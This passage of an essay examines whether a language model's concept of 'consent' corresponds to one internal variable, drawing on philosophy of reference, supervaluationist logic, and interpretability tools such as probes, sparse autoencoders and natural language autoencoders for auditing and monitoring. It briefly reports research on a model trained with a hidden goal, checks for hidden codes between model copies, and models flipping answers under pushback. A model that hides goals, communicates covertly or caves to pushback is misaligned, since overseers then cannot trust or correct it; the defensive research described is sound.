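Suppose also that training adjusts only these two weights, to reduce the squared error $(o - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the patient consented and 0 if not. Each example changes $w_a$ in proportion to $-2(o-y)\,a$ and $w_v$ in proportion to $-2(o-y)\,v$. On every ordinary record $a = v$, so the two weights change by the same amount. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the training history does not favour either variable.

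Suppose both weights have reached 0.5 and the model trains on the record of a deceived patient, for whom $a = 1$, $v = 0$ and $y = 0$. Only $w_a$ changes. If each step is 0.1 times the amount above, $w_a$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Ordinary records then raise both weights equally until they add up to 1 again, at 0.45 and 0.55. After ten deceived patients, with enough ordinary records in between, the weights are about 0.17 and 0.83, so error correction has shifted most of the weight to the validity variable. If the training labels had counted deceived patients as consenting, it would have shifted most of the weight to the agreement variable.

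The training text of a large model probably contains some cases of this kind, in novels, court reports and discussions of medical ethics, so an exact tie is unlikely. But to find out which variable those cases favoured, researchers would need the training data and a way to trace its effect on particular weights. Outside researchers usually have neither, so on Millikan's theory the answer could easily be one that nobody can check.

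History may also fail to settle what a word refers to. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. Natural selection preserved the reflex because it caught flies, but it would have preserved it equally if the frog's brain represented small, dark, moving things, because nearly all of those were flies. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the objection that theories that base content on history leave it indeterminate. The tie between $w_a$ and $w_v$ before the first deceived patient is the same problem in a network.

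Philosophers discuss "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by accident and so has no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as he learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. A researcher who writes a new consent direction into a model's weights by hand creates a similar case on a smaller scale. On Shea's view, the direction's content would depend on what happened next, such as whether later training corrected the model's mistakes about deceived patients.

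Interpretationists start from the whole system's behaviour. Davidson held that we should interpret speakers charitably, so that most of what they say comes out true and reasonable. An interpretationist would ask the model about many kinds of agreement, including agreement to a false description, and see how it responds to correction. If it approves the operation but reverses its answer when reminded that the surgeon lied, the best interpretation may be that it means consent and overlooked something. If it keeps answering that the patient said yes and therefore consented, it may mean something closer to agreement. Since models sometimes change their answers under any pushback, the test needs a control, such as checking that the model keeps a correct judgment when someone merely asks if it is sure.

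This kind of evidence concerns what the model means, and it may not distinguish between the variables. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that behaviour alone doesn't show how a system produces its answers. One of his examples is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped its hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2 but was reading cues from the people around it. Robert Williams points out that interpretationists are also the most vulnerable to the permutation argument, because their theories often give causal links no role in fixing reference.

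These theories can imply different answers about which of two variables a word refers to. Lewis thought that researchers couldn't settle the matter by agreeing to use one theory, because how reference gets settled isn't up to us. If he is right, one theory may be correct whether or not philosophers ever agree on it, but even that theory may leave some candidates tied.

### Does the question rest on a mistake?

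Perhaps we shouldn't expect a word to refer to an internal variable. In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) observed that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, partly because other people in his community could tell the difference. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Similarly, a patient can mean something definite by "consent" without having thought about lying surgeons, and without any single brain state that fixes the meaning.

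The same may hold for language models. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that we should judge them by theories of what gives words their meaning, rather than theories of what gives mental states their content. He applies Millikan's theory and Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names. If a model's words can get their meaning from the practice of the people who use them, "the patient did not consent" could be about consent whichever variables produced it. The word would then refer to something that patients do, so it would be a mistake to ask which variable it refers to.

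That may be right about the word, but anyone who edits or monitors a network still has to choose a variable. "Set consent to zero" is not yet an instruction that one can carry out on activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) explains why. Let $h$ be the function that a researcher uses to turn activations into concept values, and let $f_c$ be an edit to those values. If $h$ is reversible, the edit to the activations is

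$$f_z = h^{-1} \circ f_c \circ h$$

which means converting the activations to concept values, making the edit, and converting back. Two researchers who use different versions of $h$ will therefore make different changes to the network when they carry out the same edit to "consent".

With weights of 0.17 on the agreement variable and 0.83 on the validity variable, an ordinary record of a patient who consented gives a total of 1. Setting the agreement variable to zero leaves 0.83, and the model still doesn't flag the operation, but it does when setting the validity variable to zero leaves 0.17. Which variable we choose also matters for monitoring, because an alarm that sounds when the agreement variable is 0 would never sound for a patient who was deceived into agreeing. The choice can depend on the purpose, without a theory of reference. A hospital that wants to protect patients from lies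 needs to monitor the validity variable, while one that only wants to know whether its staff obtained the patient's agreement can use the agreement variable.

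## Can statements about a model's concept of consent be true when several candidates fit?

A hospital that monitors the agreement variable and one that monitors the validity variable would still agree about most patients. If a patient refuses an operation, both variables are 0, so one can say, without deciding which is "the consent variable", that the model doesn't represent her as having consented. Philosophers developed a logic for vague words such as "bald" and "red" that also covers statements like this.

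### Ways to sharpen a word

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. One of his examples is an invented word, "nice", with only two rules: any number above 15 is nice, and any number below 13 is not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open. Deciding each one either way gives eight sharp versions of the word. Fine calls each version a precisification, and it is admissible if it respects everything already settled about the word.

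A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification, and superfalse if it is false on every one. "20 is nice" is supertrue, "10 is nice" is superfalse, and "14 is nice" is neither. "Either 14 is nice or it isn't" is supertrue, because 14 is either nice or not nice on each precisification. Supervaluationism is the view that truth in a vague language is supertruth. It keeps the theorems of classical logic but allows some sentences to be neither true nor false.

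Settled facts can also connect open cases. Suppose speakers agree that any number larger than a nice number is nice. This doesn't settle whether 13, 14 or 15 is nice, but only four of the eight precisifications fit this rule, namely those where the nice numbers start at 13, 14, 15 or 16. "If 13 is nice, so is 14" is true on all four, so it is supertrue even though both of its parts are open. Fine calls these links penumbral connections. In his example, a blob on the border between pink and red is neither determinately pink nor determinately red, but "the blob is pink and red" is false because no admissible precisification makes it both.

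### Two quantities called "mass"

The closest precedent for several internal variables fitting one word comes from physics. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that "mass", as Newtonians used it, partially referred to two quantities that Einstein's physics distinguishes, and did not determinately refer to either. These are proper mass, which is the same at any speed, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1.25 times proper mass, but at the speed of an airliner they differ by about one part in three trillion, far too little for ordinary measurements to detect.

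Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass doesn't change with speed. The first belief is true only of relativistic mass and the second only of proper mass. If we treat these quantities as two ways of making "mass" precise, each belief is neither true nor false. But the claim that both hold is superfalse, meaning false on either reading, because neither quantity satisfies both. "A full cart has more mass than the same cart empty" is supertrue, meaning true on both.

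Field's case resembles the search for a consent variable more than "bald" does, because it involves a few distinct candidates instead of a gradual boundary. Newtonians also did not know there was a choice to make. Once physicists knew of both quantities, they could give each its own name.

### Three candidates for "consent"

Suppose a model has three variables that could be its consent variable, each with a value of 1 or 0. Candidate A is 1 for any signed agreement, B is 1 for any uncoerced agreement, and C is 1 only if the agreement is both informed and uncoerced. Each candidate is one way to make the phrase "the model's consent variable" precise.

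Speakers have settled that coerced agreement is not consent. A is 1 for a patient who signs at gunpoint, so a precisification that picks A conflicts with this usage and is not admissible. The last two columns show the status of the statement "the consent variable is 1" before and after we rule out A.

| Record | A | B | C | With A, B and C | With B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the form and signed freely | 1 | 1 | 1 | supertrue | supertrue |
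| Understood the risks and agreed freely aloud, never signed | 0 | 1 | 1 | open | supertrue |
| Signed freely without reading the form | 1 | 1 | 0 | open | open |
| Read the form and signed at gunpoint | 1 | 0 | 0 | open | superfalse |

With only B and C left, the informed signature determinately counts as consent, the signature at gunpoint determinately doesn't, and whether the unread form counts is open. In general, as long as at least one candidate remains, ruling one out can settle open statements but never reopens settled ones. Adding a candidate has the reverse effect.

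If nobody has said whether the form is for surgery or a contract, the word "consent" doesn't settle whether an unread form counts as consent. We therefore have to sharpen both "consented", as applied to people, and "the consent variable". If we sharpen them separately, the statement "the consent variable is 1 for exactly the people who consented" has four readings. It is true when the variable matches the standard for people and false when it doesn't, so it is neither supertrue (true on every reading) nor superfalse (false on every reading).

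But researchers introduced "the consent variable" as a name for whatever tracks consent, so any way of making "consent" precise should also settle which variable the name refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) describes a similar connection. If someone points at a cloud and says "that is a cloud", it is unclear exactly which droplets belong to the cloud and which droplets "that" includes. The sentence is still supertrue, meaning true on every way of making its vague terms precise, because "that" always picks out whatever counts as the cloud. If "the consent variable" and "consent" are connected in the same way, the statement that the consent variable is 1 for exactly the people who consented is supertrue too.

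This result depends on the model. If the model had B but not C, the statement "the model has a variable that tracks consent" would be true on a standard that only requires consent to be uncoerced and false on one that also requires it to be informed, so its truth would be open. The statement is supertrue only if the model has a variable for every admissible standard. Someone who correctly reports that it is supertrue has learned something about the network, even without saying which variable is the right one.

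### Exactly one variable, but none in particular

Now take the statement "exactly one variable is what 'consent' names". It is true if the word names B, and also true if it names C, so it is supertrue. "B is what 'consent' names" is true on one precisification and false on the other, and so is the same statement about C. Fine writes $D$ for "it is definitely the case that". If $N(x)$ means that $x$ is what "consent" names, and $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one", then

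$$D\,\exists! x\,N(x) \ \text{is true, but}\ \ \exists! x\,D\,N(x)\ \text{is false.}$$

So it is definitely true that there is exactly one such variable, but no variable is definitely the one.

Lewis and others have used supervaluationism to solve a puzzle about clouds. A cloud thins out gradually at its edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud, yet there is only one cloud. Every admissible way of making "cloud" precise picks out exactly one of these collections. "There is one cloud" is therefore determinately true, although no collection is determinately the cloud.

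The solution is plausible for clouds because anyone who looks up can see that there is only one, so no admissible precisification puts two there. Nobody has made a matching observation about consent variables. Each precisification has exactly one variable only because we chose to give a singular phrase one referent. The sentence "'Consent' names exactly one variable" would be supertrue with two candidates or two hundred, even if the candidates had different values for most patients. Its supertruth is therefore no evidence about how the model is organised.

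The original uniqueness claim was that exactly one variable *meets the conditions* for being what the word names. As far as speakers have settled what the conditions require, both B and C meet them, so the claim is false. One could defend the claim by sharpening "consent" within the conditions as well, since B tracks only the uncoerced standard and C only the informed one. That defence fails if the model computes informed, uncoerced agreement twice, in separate directions with slightly different errors, because two variables would then meet the informed standard and nothing about consent would favour either.

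A common objection to supervaluationism is that it makes "there is one" true when no particular example makes it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis replied that we already accept such statements elsewhere. For example, I can owe you a horse without owing you any particular horse. But any horse will settle that debt, whereas an engineer who has to monitor "the consent variable" can't use B and C interchangeably, because they differ on every unread form.

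The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* raises a worry about honesty. A supervaluationist has to assert that some day is the last day of a person's childhood, then add that this doesn't mean there is a sharp threshold. Likewise, a company that said its model had exactly one consent variable would have to add that nobody could point to it. Readers could easily miss the difference. Supervaluationists themselves often explain other puzzles about vagueness by saying that people confuse "definitely, there is an F" with "there is a definite F". Robert Williams objects that people who made this mistake would deny that there is definitely a mountain in front of them, because none of the candidates is definitely the mountain. People don't deny this, so the confusion may be less common than supervaluationists think.

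Lewis's second solution is that all the collections of droplets are clouds, but we count them as one because they are nearly identical. The philosopher Dan López de Sa argues for this solution and against the first. It seems right for two consent directions with almost the same firing pattern and effects. On another version, we count things as one if they overlap at all, so a house with its garage and the same house without it count as one house. Every case of C is also a case of B, so on this version B and C would count as one variable. But people don't always count this way. Three routes to the office that all start at the same front door are still three routes. Counting B and C as one would also hide the difference that matters for monitoring.

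### Which candidates are admissible?

Everything so far depends on which candidates are admissible, and Fine officially leaves "admissible" undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a precisification as admissible if it keeps every determinately true sentence true and every determinately false one false, but applying this definition still requires deciding which sentences those are.

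"Coerced agreement is not consent" is easy to judge, but whether uninformed agreement counts as consent depends on the setting. The usual standard for surgery rules out B and leaves only C, so signing a form unread is determinately not consent. The usual standard for contracts rules out C and leaves only B, so signing a form unread determinately is consent. A statement about a model's concept of consent can therefore be supertrue in one setting and superfalse in another, and it is incomplete unless it specifies the setting.

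A company could write in its specification that "consent" means informed, uncoerced agreement. This would determine what the company's own term means, but leave the ordinary word as vague as before. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Other people would take this as a special use of the word for a special purpose. If the company then told the public that its model respects consent, it would have to say which of the two meanings it intended.

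Facts about the word "consent" are also not enough to decide which variables count as candidates. Suppose the model has all three variables, but its flags depend only on A, and later layers don't use B or C. If we rule out A because of what "consent" means, "the consent variable is 0 for the patient who signed at gunpoint" is supertrue, even though the model doesn't flag the case. The statement would hide that mistake. We could avoid this by also requiring a candidate to drive behaviour in the right way, but then none of the three qualifies, because A doesn't fit the word's meaning and B and C don't affect the flags.

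If the list of candidates is empty, every sentence is true of all its members, even a contradiction. Fine avoids this problem by requiring at least one precisification. If no variable is good enough, "the consent variable" refers to nothing, and the uniqueness claim is false. Lowering the standard until variable A qualifies would be worse, because "the consent variable is 1 for a signature at gunpoint" would then be supertrue.

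The word "admissible" is vague. Any real variable will sometimes be wrong, so requiring a candidate never to count coerced agreement as consent would probably rule out all of them. We have to tolerate some errors, and nothing settles whether the limit should be 1% or 2%. The words in the settled sentences are vague too. Suppose an employee agrees to a medical test because her manager threatened to dismiss her, and that this is a borderline case of coercion. B and C are both 0 for her, but a fourth candidate, E, is 1. The statement that the consent variable is 1 for her is open if E is admissible and superfalse if it is not. Since it is unclear whether E is admissible, it is also unclear whether the statement is open.

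Fine calls this higher-order vagueness and considers two ways it could end. At some level the boundaries might become firm, and we could treat anything that looks like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. Otherwise, the set of admissible precisifications is intrinsically vague, and so is what our language means. The first option suggests reporting on a model cautiously, by including doubtful candidates such as E and asserting only what is still supertrue. This rules out some statements. Later dictionaries may also turn up new candidates, so a claim that is supertrue today could become indeterminate next year, although the model hasn't changed.

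Fine later gave up the supervaluationist approach. Suppose a doctor lists ten risks, and patients understand anywhere from none to all of them. On his earlier view, it is supertrue that some number of risks is just enough for informed consent, although no number is determinately that one. On his newer view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, vagueness belongs to the whole range of cases. Someone who goes through the patients in order of how many risks they understand must suspend judgment somewhere, but no patient is a borderline case in isolation. On this view it would be a mistake to call the unread form open by itself, as the table of records does. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objects that Fine's new logic rejects too many harmless inferences.

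### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Supervaluationism is one rule for combining the verdicts of B and C, and there are others. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, compare them with tools from the theory of how a group, such as a panel of judges, combines its members' opinions. They prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five conditions:

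- It works for any pattern of verdicts, provided each candidate's own verdicts obey classical logic.
- Whatever follows from true statements is true.
- If the candidates agree on everything, their shared verdicts stand.
- Whether a statement is true overall depends only on the candidates' verdicts on that statement.
- Every candidate can make a difference in at least some cases.

The proof is short when there are only two candidates, B and C. The conditions imply that if support from certain candidates is enough to make one statement true, it is enough for any statement. Support from both B and C must be enough, because they might agree on everything. Suppose support from either one alone were also enough. Then "the unread form is consent" would be true because of B, and "the unread form is not consent" would be true because of C. Their conjunction follows from them, so this contradiction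 would also have to be true, although neither candidate supports it. Suppose instead that B's support alone is enough and C's is not. Then C never makes a difference, which the last condition forbids. The only remaining rule is that a statement is true exactly when both candidates support it.

The conditions can't all hold if we also require every statement to be either true or false. List and colleagues prove that if we then give up the last condition, the truth of every statement must depend on one candidate alone. They connect this with epistemicism, the view that a vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't know. Williamson, its best-known defender, thinks the boundary depends on how so many speakers use the word that it is as unpredictable as the weather months ahead. For a consent variable, the unknown fact that settles the matter might be a detail of the training history that slightly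 favoured C. The theorem shows only what an epistemicist must accept. It doesn't show that such a fact exists or identify the privileged candidate.

Subvaluationism makes a statement true if it is true on at least one candidate, and false if it is false on at least one, so "the unread form is consent" is both true and false. Fine suspects that the dispute with supervaluationism may be purely verbal, and for an auditor it often would be. An auditor who flags an operation whenever "there was consent" is not supertrue (true on every candidate) will flag the same operations as one who flags it whenever "there was no consent" is true on at least one candidate.

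In three-valued logics, each basic statement is instead true, false or neither, and the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. In strong Kleene logic, for example, "P or Q" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise neither. The table compares the four approaches when B and C are the only candidates.

| Approach | "The unread form is consent" | "It is consent or it isn't" | "Exactly one of B and C is what 'consent' names" |
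|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | neither | true | true |
| Subvaluationism | both | true | true |
| Strong Kleene logic | neither | neither | neither |
| Epistemicism | true or false, but unknowable | true | true |

Strong Kleene logic avoids the suspiciously easy truth in the last column. But Fine has a strong objection to any logic that determines a compound's value only from the values of its parts. "B is what 'consent' names, and so is C" should be false, because we are looking for one referent. "B is what 'consent' names, and so is B" should be as unsettled as "B is what 'consent' names". Both compounds have two unsettled parts, so any such logic must give them the same value.

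Some familiar ways of reasoning fail under supervaluationism. If "the consent variable is 1" is supertrue, then so is "the consent variable is determinately 1", so the second follows from the first. But "it is not 1" doesn't follow from "it is not determinately 1", as it would in classical logic, because for the unread form the premise is true and the conclusion isn't. An auditor who finds that a model doesn't determinately represent someone as having consented therefore can't conclude that the model represents them as not having consented.

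If a majority of candidates decides which statements are true, two statements can each be true while their conjunction is false. List and colleagues show that this can't happen if the candidates line up on a single scale, and that the majority then always agrees with the middle candidate. If we consider only signed agreements, A, B and C run from lenient to strict, so the majority agrees with B and counts the unread form as consent. If we replace A with a candidate that is stricter than C and requires patients to explain the risks in their own words, C is in the middle and the verdict reverses. The verdict could also depend on how finely an SAE divides the activations, because a vote would count five slightly different versions of C in a larger dictionary as five candidates. Under supervaluationism, exact copies of a candidate make no difference, but a single candidate that doesn't belong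 on the list can leave open a statement that all the others support.

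## What can be checked in a model if no single variable stands for the word?

A hospital can test whether a model's handling of consent depends on signed forms without deciding which variable is "the consent variable". It can run the same test on every admissible candidate. A claim that holds for all of them is supertrue (true however one makes "consent" precise), and the hospital can rely on it to the extent that the list of candidates is complete.

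### Testing every candidate

An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write the claim for one setting, with a blank where the variable goes. "In surgery records, ___ keeps its value when someone deletes the signed form" can be tested. "The model understands consent" can't.
2. Collect candidates with several methods, such as probes trained on different labelled cases and latents from SAEs of different sizes and seeds. Ablate the main ones and add whatever takes over, because tests on the intact model can miss backups.
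3. Fix the rules for admission before testing the claim. These are the settled cases a candidate must get right, the error rate allowed, and the effect it must have on the model's flags.
4. Write test records for each type of case instead of drawing records at random, because the cases that separate candidates, such as deceived patients, are rare.
5. Test every admissible candidate on the same records. Report whether the claim holds for all, some or none, and list the records on which candidates disagree.
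6. Repeat the test with slightly stricter and looser rules for admission. Report separately any rejected variable that the flags depend on.

The table shows what a report might look like, with invented numbers. Each number is the percentage of 200 surgery records on which the claim held, and the auditor required at least 90%.

| Invented example: claim about the variable | Probe | Latent from a small SAE | Four latents from a large SAE | Report |
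|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its value when the signed form is deleted | 96 | 95 | 97 | holds for all |
| It falls when the record adds that the surgeon lied about the operation | 95 | 8 | 96 | open |
| Lowering it leaves the model's judgments about harm unchanged | 41 | 55 | 38 | fails for all |

The hospital can say that the model's consent variable doesn't depend on the form, because this is true of all three candidates. The second row shows that the small SAE's latent tracks agreement, while the other two candidates track something closer to valid consent.

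Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. The evidence can still support a claim that holds for every explanation in the class. But that claim is only as reliable as the search for candidate explanations. Three probes trained on the same labelled records may make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

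Tests like the one in the third row matter because steering one concept often changes others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated more than 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied how two small models represented them. Most SAE latents were sensitive to only one of these concepts, but steering the best latent for one concept often changed several. Each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving.

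Mueller and colleagues also controlled how often two concepts occurred together. Probes trained on the activations identified the concepts equally well when the correlation between two of them was below about 0.5, and less well when it was higher. Consent and signatures are probably more strongly correlated than that in hospital records, so a probe, like an SAE, needs training records in which one occurs without the other.

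### Probes for known concepts, SAEs for unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified than to detecting or steering concepts already specified. They call a concept "known" if the researcher can name it at the start, and "unknown" if the aim is to find out which concept answers a question, even if the answer is a familiar concept such as surprise.

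The evidence about known concepts comes from two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues set up 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers on either the activations of Gemma-2-9B or the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The latents gave no advantage, even when there were few training examples or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting the model or training it further also steered it better than SAEs did. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

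Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs do worse than probes at detection because they lose information. An SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly, so its latents carry less information than a probe can read from the original activation.

SAEs did better when the concept was unknown. Movva and colleagues looked for features of news headlines that predict how many readers click on them. Hypotheses from an SAE were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable latent matters less in this kind of work because, once researchers have the idea, they can label the headlines for it directly and stop using the latent.

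Peng, Movva and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. They reply that many important questions don't, such as which features of an application affect a model's hiring decisions. The second is that the division between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, because SAEs may come to work well on known concepts too. They accept this and point to some encouraging results.

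Other research also supports using labelled examples for detection. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the tests for that property. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a model's own neurons without any training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods, so labels seem to matter more for detection than for steering.

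An auditor knows to look for "consent" but may not know what the model uses in its place. Searching for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that predict which records the model flags might turn up an unexpected one for signature lines. The auditor could then label records separately for signatures and for consent, and train a probe on each set of labels.

A probe can't settle what "consent" means, because it learns the standard of whoever labelled the cases. If one person counts signing an unread form as consent and another doesn't, their labels will produce different probes. Both probes are candidates if their standards are admissible and the model uses what they measure.

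### Reading priorities between values

Sometimes an auditor cares more about which value a model favors when two conflict than about whether the model represents a value. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tried to determine this from the model's activations. They wrote requests in which two of ten values conflict. In one, a user says that a friend has allowed them to publish the story of her breakup in a newsletter, and asks the model to write it up with the details she sent. Here privacy conflicts with autonomy, which they define as "preserving user agency and informed choice".

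An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. The difference between the two scores is the margin, which runs from −100 to 100. Che and Wu then predicted the margin from the activation $h$, using one direction $a$ for all the conflicts and one number $\lambda$ for each value:

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,(a \cdot h)$$

The method fits a separate direction for each pair of values, extracts the main direction the pairs share, and chooses a number for each value so that the differences between the numbers best match the pairs. It can then predict conflicts it has no labels for. For example, if the numbers for honesty and privacy come from their conflicts with other values, the difference between them gives a prediction for honesty against privacy.

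In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average AUROC for value pairs left out of training was 0.69 to 0.81. Scoring each version of the instructions separately kept a readout from doing well just by detecting which value the instructions favoured. Predictions were nearly as good as those from a readout trained on the pair itself when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, but weaker for conflicts between protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

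With some labels for the target pair, the same direction also served as a warning signal before the model wrote anything. In three Qwen models, its AUROC at the last prompt token was 0.79 to 0.88, versus 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompt.

Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B on eight pairs. Pushing the activations one way and then the other changed the margin by an average of 59.0 points with directions fitted to the pair itself, 42.8 with directions built from other pairs, and 3.2 with random directions. But in 86% of 90 comparisons, a direction fitted to a different pair also changed the margin by more than 10 points. Steering may therefore mostly affect a general trade-off between protecting people and doing what the user asks, rather than the two values in question.

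The method can also predict the order of two values backwards. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that honesty is 0.50 above autonomy and privacy is 0.45 above autonomy, so honesty is 0.05 above privacy. If privacy's only measured conflict is with autonomy, overestimating that gap by 0.10 reverses the order. With ten pairs in the data, privacy did have only one measured conflict, and the method got the order of honesty and privacy wrong in 88% of resampled datasets for the largest Qwen model, though adding six more pairs helped.

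The evidence has other limits. Che and Wu wrote all the requests themselves, used one AI model as the judge, and steered only one model at one layer. In the Qwen models, the judge gave a clear verdict on 81% of responses for the original ten pairs but only 46% for the six conflicts between protective values. The prediction tests left out responses without a clear verdict.

An auditor who reads margins doesn't have to find a consent variable. In the newsletter example, the auditor only needs to know whether the model is about to publish the friend's details. But the judge still needs a standard for scoring that action. Whether publishing the details respects "informed choice" depends on whether the friend knew how much the user would print, so the vagueness of the value word still affects the scoring.

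### Translating activations into text

Researchers can train a model to describe an activation in words, without choosing variables in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the second copy is necessary because researchers don't know what an activation encodes and so can't check a description directly.

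If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

$$1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average and 1 for a perfect one. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both began as copies of the model. Without training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

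The descriptions helped explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. They also asked an AI agent to find out why a model trained to have a hidden goal was misbehaving. With the descriptions, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

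The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description of its activation. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet about a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, made matching changes to the rest, and rebuilt the activation from both the original and the edited description. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

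But the descriptions often contain false details. Descriptions of a passage about Korean history included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. The specifics matter for consent, because a description of a hospital record may be right that the passage concerns medical consent but wrong about whether the patient signed.

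The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a training run would take too much compute. It may also miss information that a model can't put into words.

Despite these problems, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

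Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving workable. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. After several incidents of unwanted behaviour, the team also needs to find out what a model was representing when it acted.

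Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly moved from full explanation to practical problems a year earlier.

### The translator's words

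A text description avoids part of the uniqueness problem. It does not require choosing a dictionary size, and it can describe a patient agreeing under pressure without a latent for pressured agreement. But if the description contains the word "consented", the auditor has to find out what the verbalizer uses it for. The verbalizer might write "consented" for both agreement and valid consent, or use several words for one internal variable.

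The verbalizer's choice of words comes partly from its training. It was first trained on summaries that Claude wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Later training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the two copies weren't communicating in a hidden code. It also suggests that the exact words matter little for reconstruction, so this later training may do little to make the verbalizer write "consented" rather than "agreed".

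An auditor can test this with the case of the patient whose surgeon lied to her. They could write two versions of the description, one saying that she agreed to what the surgeon told her and the other that she validly consented, and rebuild an activation from each. If the activations differ, the auditor can add the difference to the list of candidate directions and test it like the others. If they are nearly the same, the reconstructor doesn't distinguish the two standards, and the word "consented" in a description is no evidence that the model applied one rather than the other.
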